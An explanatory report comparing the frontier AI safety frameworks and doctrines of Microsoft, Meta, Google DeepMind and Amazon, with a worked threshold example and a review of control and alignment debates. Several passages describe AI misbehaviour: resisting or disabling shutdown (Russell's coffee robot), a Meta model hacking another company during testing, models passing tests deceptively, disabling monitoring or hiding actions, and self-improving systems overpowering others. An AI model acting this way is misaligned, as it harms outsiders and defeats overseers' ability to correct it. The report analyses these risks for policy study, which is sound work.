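# Containment, openness and responsible scaling: the AI safety doctrines of Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon

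## The four companies and how a safety framework works

Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon all build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each company has published a safety framework, a set of rules for testing those models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for acting on the results. The four frameworks look similar on paper. The companies differ more in how they explain the danger and in what they think a developer owes the public. A company's doctrine is its explanation of the danger together with the rules it writes for itself.

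Microsoft AI, the division that Mustafa Suleyman runs, puts containment first, meaning enforceable limits on what an AI system can do, whatever its values, so that it stays subordinate to people. In September 2026 the division asked the public to comment on a code of conduct for its own models (*Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). Microsoft has launched its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1 (Thurrott, *Build 2026*, 2026), and in November Microsoft AI announced seven more models, including some for coding and cyber defence (*Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). It has also finished the first stage of training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Microsoft still sells OpenAI's models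 to its cloud customers and uses them in its Copilot products. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, told Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026) that the long-term aim is self-sufficiency.

Meta, whose AI unit is Meta Superintelligence Labs, argues for spreading AI widely, above all through models that anyone can download, such as its current Muse Spark Open. But Meta also builds closed models (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*), so its doctrine describes only some of its models.

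Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the maker of the Gemini models, ties safeguards to measured capabilities. When tests show that a model has reached a given level of dangerous ability, the company has to strengthen the model's protections to match. This policy is usually called responsible scaling.

Of the four companies, Amazon says the least in public. It treats severe risk as a matter of product security, to be tested for and guarded against before a product ships. Its models used to be called Nova, but *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company began winding down most of that line and moved the work to a new group, Frontier Model Research, under Pieter Abbeel. On 1 December the group released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify. The launch post, *Introducing Amazon Ergo*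 (Amazon, 2026), reported that Ergo completed 65% of a set of in-house software tasks at the first attempt, more than any other downloadable model in the comparison but well short of the 85% completed by Anthropic's closed model Opus 5.5.

A comparison of these companies should cover where each doctrine assumes the risk comes from and who bears that risk, especially if the assumption is wrong. It should also distinguish commitments that constrain a company's conduct from those that describe what it would have done anyway.

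### From a feared harm to a release decision

Under every framework, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must add certain protections before going further. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all four companies belong, uses the term "if-then" for this reasoning. The steps are easier to follow with an invented model, Larch, whose developer is close to finishing its training.

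The developer begins by naming a severe harm. Frameworks concentrate on harms that have a credible route to catastrophe, would be large in scale and hard to reverse, and would be more likely with AI than with existing tools. They leave aside most of what can go wrong with AI, such as bias or bad advice. As a guide to scale, the Frontier Model Forum cites the British government's risk register, where "catastrophic" starts at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. Larch's developer chooses a cyberattack that cuts off a large city's water. It then works backwards to ask who might do this and what stops them now, an exercise that security engineers call threat modelling. It concludes that the people to worry about have ordinary computing skills and a motive, but cannot break into industrial control systems unaided.

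This is a fear of misuse, harm done by people who use a model for bad ends. The developer might instead have feared misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Larch might, for example, break into the water company's network on its own initiative while doing an unrelated job. That fear would call for tests of what Larch does when nobody has asked for an attack, rather than what it can do for an attacker. Not every company's rules cover both risks. In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, compared twelve companies' frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that Google DeepMind listed misalignment as a risk domain of its own, while Meta listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

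The next part of a framework is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. Developers usually express it as uplift, meaning how much more able a person is to carry out a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. Larch's developer decides that the model will cross the threshold if it at least doubles the share of novices who can break into a replica of a water plant's control network. The developer also sets a lower alert threshold on a quick automated test, which it runs every few weeks during training, so that it has warning before the model crosses the capability threshold.

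Larch triggers the alert, so the developer runs the full trial. Forty novices get the internet and ordinary software. Another forty get the same plus a version of Larch that does not refuse requests. The testers want to measure the most the model can do, and testing a version that refuses would understate the danger. Amazon, in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, writes of "maximal capability assessments" for the same reason. Four people in the first group get in, and fourteen in the second. Larch has raised the success rate from 10% to 35%, which is three and a half times the baseline and far above the threshold.

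So the developer adds safeguards. It tightens security around the model's weights, the file of trained parameters, because anyone who stole that file would have the whole model. It also trains Larch to refuse to help with attacks and adds a filter that blocks suspicious conversations.

The company then has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards on. A new group of forty novices tries the task with the protected model, and five succeed. The difference between five and four is small, and with groups this size it could easily be chance. A reassuring result could also be chance, and a patient attacker may find a way around the filter that forty novices missed in two days. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such estimates are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, where engineers can draw on historical failure rates. Some developers set out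 their full argument in a safety case, a document that gives the evidence that a model is safe enough for a given use.

In the last step, the company decides whether to release the model, restrict it to chosen customers or hold it back. The company has a financial interest in releasing it, though California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### How the form of release changes the risk

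Larch's developer has so far assumed hosted deployment, which means it offers the model only through its own products or interface and keeps the weights private. Every conversation passes through the developer's filter. If someone finds a way to defeat the filter, the developer can fix the filter the same day, close the person's account or switch Larch off.

Under cloud-shared deployment, customers reach the model through a cloud platform, often another company's. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models this way on Azure. Amazon also uses this arrangement, and in December 2026 it announced that its Bedrock platform would carry OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, according to the Japanese trade report *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (クラウド Watch, 2026). Control is then split among several parties. The developer knows the model best, the cloud provider runs the machines and knows the customers,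 and a customer may have built the application in which the harm occurs, so a suspicious pattern can go unnoticed by all of them.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. When Ergo came out, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described the appeal to businesses in a post that Herrera quotes: "Fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products." Customers gain control over cost and data, and no supplier can take the model away from them, but the developer also can't take it away from an attacker. The conversation filter runs on the developer's servers and isn't part of the release, and a skilled user can remove the refusals with further training. The relevant figure for an open release of Larch is therefore closer to fourteen in forty than to five.

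Defenders of openness reply that crossing a threshold shouldn't always rule out publishing a model, because the right measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose a rival's open-weight model is already on the internet and gets twelve novices in forty through the same test. Publishing Larch then adds two successes instead of ten, because an attacker who couldn't get Larch would use the other model.

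The reply is fair, but if every developer measures itself against the latest release, each new model can add two more successful novices. After five such releases, by any mix of companies, the number who succeed rises from twelve in forty to twenty-two, more than half, though each increase looked small. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it, and some companies use one. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as METR quotes it, compares the model with a world without generative AI. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that a careful developer may have to hold back a model while less careful ones publish its equal, so holding it back protects nobody. No test of Larch can settle which baseline is right, so the developer has to choose one beforehand, and in this example the choice determines whether Larch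 looks dangerous.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The four companies did not develop their similar frameworks independently. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai also agreed to them.

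The central promise was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes most of the steps that Larch's developer followed. Companies would assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and take advice from trusted parties such as their home governments. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below that level.

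The agreement is voluntary and contains no penalty for breaking a promise. It leaves the main judgements to the companies, which may define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. They may also change their approach if they explain the change in public, and may withhold commercially sensitive details. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but added that regulation would have to accompany it. In the same announcement Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, praised the open release of Meta's Llama 3 model. Signing did not require Meta to give up its doctrine of openness or other companies to adopt it.

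All four companies published the frameworks they had promised. Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon followed, and in the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR counted nine new frameworks since the previous August, including these three. Amazon cites its endorsement of the Seoul commitments as a reason for its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, in which it promises not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place".

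That sentence covers only deployment. The Seoul promise also covered development, which matters because a company can use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it. When METR checked the frameworks in December 2025, it found conditions for halting deployment in all four, and conditions for halting development in all but Amazon's.

It is also unclear which models the promises cover. The signatories defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, that excludes any model slightly behind the leaders, and a company that is catching up could argue that it has no obligations yet. Amazon's Ergo would test this definition. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, by Amazon's figures, it scored 74.2, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2; on a benchmark of scientific work, it scored 21.3 to Astra's 67.9.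 However, Amazon advertises Ergo as a "frontier" model, which would make it hard for the company to argue that the commitments do not apply.

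## Microsoft: contain AI first, then align it

Microsoft's doctrine is mostly the work of Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, later started the chatbot company Inflection AI and joined Microsoft in 2024. He had already made his argument in *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book about AI and synthetic biology written with Michael Bhaskar. Its main concern is containment, meaning a society's ability to control a technology, limit it and if necessary shut it down. Suleyman argues from history that useful technologies nearly always spread. Nuclear weapons come closest to an exception, and governments have held those back only partly and at great expense. He expected AI to be even harder to contain, because it is cheap to copy, improves quickly, has uses almost everywhere and can increasingly act without a person. The book treats restraint by companies as only one layer of containment,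 and its ten closing steps also include a safety research programme on the scale of Apollo, outside audits, control over scarce inputs such as advanced chips, and treaties.

### Why control comes first

By November 2025, "contain" had a narrower meaning. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) used it for securing and controlling a particular system, and used "align" for making the system care enough about people not to harm them. The essay is about superintelligence, AI that goes far beyond human performance at every task. Such a system would keep improving after its developers first made it safe, so they would have to keep containing and aligning it forever, and every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to this problem.

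The essay asked for containment and alignment together, and the idea of putting containment first came later. In January 2026 LatestLY, an Indian news site, reported that Suleyman wanted the industry to put safety and containment ahead of full alignment and thought it was in danger of confusing control with cooperation.

There is a good case for containing AI before aligning it. Developers can't yet read a model's values directly, so they infer them from its behaviour, but a model that has only learned what testers want to see can behave as well in a test as one with good values. Limits are easier to check. If a model is meant to run on a machine with no route to the internet, an engineer can look for a route, and the result doesn't depend on the model's values. If alignment fails while the limits hold, the developer can still study and retrain the model, a chance it may lose if there are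 no limits.

Containment makes a model less useful. A model with no internet access can't repair a customer's server, and each permission that makes an assistant more useful also loosens its containment.

Suleyman proposes to get around this by building what he calls humanist superintelligence, which would have real restrictions on its autonomy and would mostly work within one domain, such as medicine or energy. In a shorter commentary, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that it must remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". He expects a set of narrow systems to be easier to contain and align than one general system that improves without limit. His example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft medical system that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with what he says is about 20% at best for human doctors.

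MAI-DxO is less narrow than it looks, because it is an orchestrator, a program that directs general-purpose language models through the steps of a diagnosis. The hospital gets a narrow tool, but someone still has to train the general models it relies on. Microsoft now trains such models itself, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes one of them, MAI-Thinking-1, as general-purpose. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, the fact sheet for customers, presents the model as an example of humanist superintelligence, which it explains as serving people and organisations instead of replacing them. In moving from essay to product, Microsoft has kept the idea that AI should be subordinate to people more fully than the idea that it should be limited to one domain.

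### The promise to stop

In December 2025, Suleyman also pledged that Microsoft would not continue developing "a system that has the potential to run away from us", a position he considered novel in the industry, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports that in the same interview he called containment and alignment "red lines" that a superintelligent tool must satisfy before release.

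The pledge required little sacrifice when Suleyman made it. A month earlier he had told Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), that his team was "a good year or two" from producing frontier models. That year has now passed, and Microsoft is training a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Suleyman acknowledged that developers who accept more risk may be able to move faster, which will test the pledge. He said that solving this collective action problem would take coordination among companies and governments. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* reports that sceptics doubt whether safety pledges can withstand the competition.

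His language sharpened in autumn 2026. In September he warned that advanced AI could become a "silicon species" that rivals humans, according to Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's way of training its Claude models could make AI impossible to control, and insisted that "AIs are not conscious", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*. In December he again said that AIs are not conscious and predicted that models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*.

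Containment depends on people being willing to switch a model off or rewrite it, and those who believe it can suffer may hesitate to do either. But Suleyman ties containment to the question of consciousness more closely than he needs to. Researchers have not settled whether an AI system could have experiences, and a company can keep the power to shut its models down whatever the answer is.

### A code of conduct for the models

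Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is the fullest set of rules to come out of this argument. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). According to the summary in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), some red lines hold whatever a user or business customer asks for. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, use deception or collusion to escape human oversight, or resist when authorised people correct them or shut them down. They must keep to their assigned task without widening its goals, and any secondary AI agents they use must follow limits at least as strict.

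Microsoft AI published the draft on 14 September 2026 and opened a six-week consultation. It plans to apply the final version to models it develops from 2027, so the models it sold in 2026 predate the code.

In Suleyman's own terms, much of this is alignment. A rule against resisting shutdown works only if training has produced a model that follows it, and containment is supposed to cover the cases where training fails. A containment rule would govern things outside the model, such as which machines it can reach, who can shut it down, and what it may do without a person's approval.

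Microsoft builds such controls, mainly for customers who run AI agents. The *Transparency Report* describes verifiable identities for agents, policies that set which tools an agent may use and under what conditions, approval steps before sensitive or irreversible actions, and a way for administrators to block an agent. These controls apply whatever the model's values are, but customers must set them up well, and busy customers have reason to approve everything.

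### How the Frontier Governance Framework rates a model

Microsoft decides whether to release a model under a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised a year later. Under the 2026 version, Microsoft tracks five capabilities. The first two concern misuse: helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and helping someone carry out destructive cyberattacks. The third is advanced autonomy, the ability to do expert-level work, including AI research, without human help. The fourth is loss of control, which covers a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct, change or shut it down. The fifth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

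Microsoft first screens its models with a test that serves as an alert threshold. The test uses benchmarks of general ability in areas such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and planning, on the theory that a model has to be good at these before it can be dangerous. Microsoft runs it during pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), after pre-training, after the later stages of training and before deployment. It repeats the screening at least every six months, because new tools and further training can make an old model more capable.

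The screening covers models that count as frontier models under European, Californian or New York law. It also covers any model, Microsoft's or another company's, that Microsoft retrains with more than a third of the computing power used to build the original. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure for another company's model, it assumes 10^25 arithmetic operations, which makes the threshold about 3.3 × 10^24. The screening doesn't appear to cover OpenAI's models if Microsoft sells them without modifying them.

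General benchmarks are imprecise, and Microsoft says it intends to replace them with direct tests of the five capabilities as those tests mature. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Microsoft accepts one only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, and Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics contest, so that contest is no longer useful. General benchmarks could also miss the narrow systems that Suleyman proposes to build. A system that knew a great deal of biology and little else could go undetected by a screening for general ability, or fall outside the legal definitions altogether.

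Microsoft gives a model that shows frontier ability what it calls a deeper capability assessment. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do by retraining it for the dangerous task or connecting it to helpful tools, and outside experts take part where Microsoft thinks the risk calls for it. The assessors also consider how much the model adds to what is already available, including open-weight models, which leaves the ratings open to risk creep, where small increases add up as the baseline rises.

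The testers rate each capability low, medium, high or critical. In biology, for example, a model rates high if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education who wants to make a known weapon. Models rated low or medium can be released under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules. If a model rates high or critical, Microsoft tightens security for the weights and adds further safeguards, and the testers then rate the model again. Executives may approve the release only if the safeguards bring the rating down to medium or below.

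### A worked example: autonomy

The levels for advanced autonomy are the easiest to apply, because Microsoft states them partly in hours of human work.

| Level | What the model can do on its own | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person less than an hour | Release under ordinary rules |
| Medium | Software jobs worth a few hours of human work, with a person stepping in when something complicated goes wrong | Release under ordinary rules |
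| High | Many kinds of task worth several days of human work, including recovery from complicated errors; or nearly all coding tasks at expert level | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Further review and safeguards, with the strictest security |

Suppose a model gets each step of a software job right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. If a job worth a few hours has ten steps and a job worth several days has sixty, the model finishes about 60% of the short jobs (0.95^10) but only 5% of the long ones, and it rates medium.

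The next version makes just as many mistakes but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, which raises its effective success rate per step to 99.5%. It now finishes 95% of the short jobs and 74% of the long ones. Better error-catching alone has raised its rating to high, which is a good reason to screen models repeatedly. If it had finished 40% of the long jobs, its rating would be unclear, because Microsoft doesn't state how often a model must succeed before it "can" do something.

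Suitable safeguards after a high rating are harder to picture for autonomous work than for biology. A model that refuses questions about nerve agents gives an attacker less help, so its rating can fall. But customers pay for a model that can work alone for three days, so developers don't want to train that ability away. Microsoft's examples of safeguards are refusals, documentation, monitoring and gradual release, none of which makes a model worse at long jobs. The most likely solution is to restrict what surrounds the model, for instance by requiring a person to approve its changes to a live system. Microsoft lets its assessors take such measures into account. The rating would then apply to one way of using the model, and might not hold for a customer who turned the approvals off.

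By these definitions, the strongest models of late 2026 are at or very close to the high level. Opus 5.5 scored 85% on Amazon's software tasks, but whether that counts as doing nearly all coding tasks at expert level depends on how hard those tasks are for experts. MAI-Thinking-1 is further behind. Microsoft AI's technical paper reports that it scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks can take a professional engineer hours to days. That suggests a medium rating, or arguably a high one.

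If Suleyman is right about 2028, Microsoft will have to deal with the critical level within about two years. A model that outperforms people at AI research at low cost would meet the definition. Microsoft concedes in the framework that security practices for critical models need further work and investment.

### What Microsoft has published about its own ratings

In its framework, Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification and relevant evaluations, while withholding details that would help attackers or competitors. The model card for MAI-Thinking-1 would be an obvious place for the classification, but it gives no level for any of the five capabilities and refers readers to the technical paper for the safety evaluations. Under several headings, including the acceptable use policy and the public summary of training data, the card has only a standard statement that the provider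 has not supplied the information.

The technical paper treats safety partly as a matter of balancing refusals against helpfulness. Anyone who trains a model faces this problem, but it concerns users who ask for harmful things and has little to do with a system that might escape human control.

Microsoft offered the model to selected customers in a private preview on Azure, which partly indicates its rating. If the company followed its own rules, either the model was too weak to need a deeper assessment after screening, or the assessment ended at low or medium for the capabilities that have levels. In the second case, the model could have been dangerous until Microsoft added safeguards. A customer who has only the card can't tell which case applies.

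### No threshold for loss of control

Microsoft added loss of control, the danger Suleyman talks about most, to the framework's list of capabilities in the February 2026 revision, along with harmful manipulation. An appendix defines low, medium, high and critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. For loss of control it has only a short paragraph, in which Microsoft writes that it is researching how to evaluate models for the risk before deployment and how to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

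The framework requires extra safeguards when a risk is rated high or critical, but it has no levels for loss of control, so that risk cannot receive a rating. Microsoft also promises in the framework to pause over any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but gives testers no way to determine when loss of control has become such a risk. Suleyman's pledge to stop work on a system that could run away has the same gap. The autonomy levels cover part of it, since a model that can automate AI research is the most likely to start improving itself. But those levels measure capability, and a very capable model may still shut down when told to.

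Microsoft's defence is that the science isn't ready, and this argument has considerable merit. Testers can measure how much a model helps with weapons in a trial like the one with Larch's novices, but they have no equivalent trial for loss of control. They want to know what a model would do if resisting shutdown might succeed, but it can't succeed in any test they build. The most worrying models might also behave best in tests. A threshold based on a poor test could do more harm than openly having no threshold, because executives would treat a pass as evidence of safety.

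That is an argument against precise thresholds, but Microsoft's other thresholds are qualitative, which it defends as suited to a young science. It could set a similarly rough threshold for loss of control. A model might rate high, for example, if in testing it switched off its own monitoring or hid its actions from its supervisors. The draft code of conduct already forbids that kind of behaviour, so Microsoft has a list of things to test for. Although passing these tests would prove little, a failure would give the company reason to stop and investigate.

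The revision also changed less than the new entries suggest. Microsoft presents the update in one passage of the *Transparency Report* as a way to address loss-of-control risks, but writes in another that the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and offer more transparency about how it already evaluates models.

The *Transparency Report* covers the year to June 2026 and still links to the February text. Microsoft has committed to discuss improvements at least every twelve months and to publish any material revision within 30 days of adopting it. The next discussion is due by February 2027, soon after the code of conduct is meant to start guiding the training of new models.

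## Meta: spread AI widely instead of concentrating it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, is more afraid of an AI system that only a few people control than of one that nobody can control, which is Suleyman's greatest fear. He wants as many people as possible to have powerful AI, so that no company, government or machine can get far ahead of everyone else. Meta spreads AI both by publishing model weights and by putting closed models into free apps with billions of users.

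### From the 2024 letter to the 2026 essay

Zuckerberg made the case for open weights in July 2024 in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Meta's Llama 3.1 models. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones, as the open operating system Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that computer companies had built. He also argued that openness suited Meta's business. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and an open standard would keep it from depending on a competitor's platform, as it depended on Apple's phones.

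On safety, he argued that large institutions could run the same models that criminals use, with far more computing power. He wanted testers to compare a model's help with what a person could find through a web search. He also doubted that secrecy would keep hostile states from getting American models, because their spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive.

A year later, in his July 2025 memo *Personal Superintelligence*, he still wanted to share the benefits of AI as broadly as possible but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The company then kept the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark, private at launch.

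Meta's current statement of its position is *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026. In it he promised that Meta would soon resume releasing "some" open models, and Muse Spark Open followed in October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers, so users, including attackers, would not need a data centre to run it.

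### Why wide access might be safer

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everybody had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has much more money and skill than the other. He applies the same reasoning to businesses and governments. He also rejects the idea that a careful developer could build one system that looks after everyone, because people want different things and a single system would have to favour some people's values over others'.

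This is a good argument, and it reveals a gap in Microsoft's doctrine. Containment, in Suleyman's sense, keeps an AI system under human control but doesn't determine which people control it, so a company could contain a model perfectly and still use it against everybody else.

*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critical commentary on the essay, calls the argument a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits or make companies pay for the harm their products cause. The objection is strongest against Meta's hosted products, because Meta can end a user's access to them, whereas people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using it. Zuckerberg's argument about power therefore supports open weights better than it supports the personal agents he expects billions of people to use.

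Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers study its internal workings, retrain it and test it without asking the developer. Zuckerberg compares this with open-source software, which he says has proved more secure because more people look for flaws and everyone can upgrade easily. He adds that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, recently relied on such models to patch vulnerabilities while dealing with a security incident.

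The comparison with software is weak because a fix to an open model doesn't stop attackers from using the old version. A repair to an open-source program protects everyone who installs it, but if a researcher finds that an open model can help make a weapon, an attacker who already has the model won't install the safer one. Outside inspection therefore mostly improves the next model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models and their regulation, credits them with enabling breakthrough research but notes that developers can't recall them.

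Zuckerberg's third argument is that defenders gain more than attackers. Both sides may have the same model, but police forces, armies and large companies have more computing power to run it on. Suppose a popular program has 100 hidden flaws. Defenders find and repair 60, while an attacker can find only five. If those five are a random draw from the 100, there is a 93% chance that the defenders missed at least one, and the attacker needs only one. If the defenders repair 99, the chance falls to 5%. In practice both sides tend to find the easy flaws first. This helps the defenders, but they still need to find nearly all of the flaws. Zuckerberg expects them to do so eventually, when superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure.

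He proposes that, until then, AI companies give governments engineers and unfinished versions of new models so that officials can repair critical systems before attackers get the same abilities. He prefers this to a fixed review period before release, which he thinks could make the United States lose its lead. His dislike of outside rules extends to Europe, where Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

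The defenders' advantage is less clear in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Zuckerberg writes that there is little history to judge by. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments and change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. That plan is workable for a hosted model, but if the first harmful case involved an open model, changing strategy would come too late for the copies already in circulation.

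### Yann LeCun's case against existential risk

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for years that AI wouldn't turn on people. He made the case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 *Scientific American* essay written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They wrote that humans evolved a drive to dominate because they are a social species whose members compete with one another. Engineers don't need to build that drive into a machine, they argued, and a machine without it would have no reason to take over, however intelligent it became. In their view, people assume that an intelligent being will want power because intelligence and ambition often go together in humans.

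LeCun later argued that AI could be made safe through engineering. His June 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed machines that plan their actions to satisfy built-in objectives. Engineers could include guardrails among those objectives and improve them, just as they had gradually made jet engines safe. In October 2024 he also told the *Wall Street Journal* that existing language models were less intelligent than a cat, so fears of a takeover made no sense.

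LeCun's comparison with a cat is out of date. Models that grew out of the ones he dismissed now do long stretches of expert software work. Meta's current AI chief, Alexandr Wang, describes systems that surpass the best humans in science, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). LeCun's argument about motives holds up better because it applies to a machine of any ability.

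The main reply came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook in October 2019. Russell argued that a machine can resist people without any drive to dominate, because avoiding interference helps with almost any goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee might meet a person who has a 2% chance of switching it off on the way. The robot succeeds 98% of the time if it leaves the person alone, and always succeeds if it can disable the person first, so a robot that picks the best plan for getting coffee will disable the person. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

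LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build a robot with that single goal. Its makers would add a rule against harming people and correct the rule if it proved inadequate. Russell doubts that anyone can write down everything that matters, and expects a capable machine to find whatever the list leaves out. The dispute depends on what the first serious failures will look like. Engineers can learn from small, visible failures, as they did with jet engines, but they may not get a second attempt if a machine can hide a failure or prevent people from correcting it.

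Some evidence has since come from a Meta model that hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, as Chan and Ortutay reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). CNN reported that the hack happened during testing. If the model was only trying to complete its test, it broke into an outsider's systems to reach an ordinary goal, much as Russell would expect. But people found out and could respond, as LeCun expects with such failures.

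LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, and Meta's doctrine no longer depends on his argument. Zuckerberg treats loss of control as a real danger and argues, for a different reason than LeCun's, that wide access reduces it.

### Many AI systems that check one another

Zuckerberg's solution to existential risk is for billions of people to have AI agents with different goals, built by several companies, so that no single system can overpower the rest. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for a leading laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons sounded.

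This changes what Meta means by alignment. Zuckerberg wants each agent to share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, instead of values the company chose. He reasons that people won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them, so once billions of people use such agents, developers must have solved alignment. But wide use proves only that people trust the agents. An agent could manage household budgets well for years and still behave badly in a rare situation that no user had met. An agent that served a fraudster would also be aligned in Zuckerberg's sense, and the fraudster's victims would have to rely on the legal and safety limits.

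He openly acknowledges the biggest threat to his plan. An AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. In that case, he writes, a system running on a fraction of the world's computing power could outweigh everyone else combined. A company with a share *s* of the world's computing power would outweigh the rest once 100*s* exceeded 1 − *s*, which happens at just under 1%.

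Zuckerberg wants companies to devote enough computing power to AI self-improvement to keep up with one another, while leaving a large majority of it to people's own goals. That works only if people get the resulting improvements almost immediately. If a company gave 20% of its computing power to a self-improving system and 80% to its customers, and only the system's share became 100 times as efficient, the system would have 25 times the customers' effective computing power (2,000 units against 80). Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time, but he doesn't explain what would happen if one got there months earlier.

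### The dangers Meta's framework covers

Meta's release rules are in version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so it may since have replaced or renamed this version.

The framework covers only harms that pass four tests:

- **Plausible:** there is a path from the model to the harm, and testers can simulate at least part of it.
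- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** people couldn't already cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools, leaving general-purpose AI aside.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

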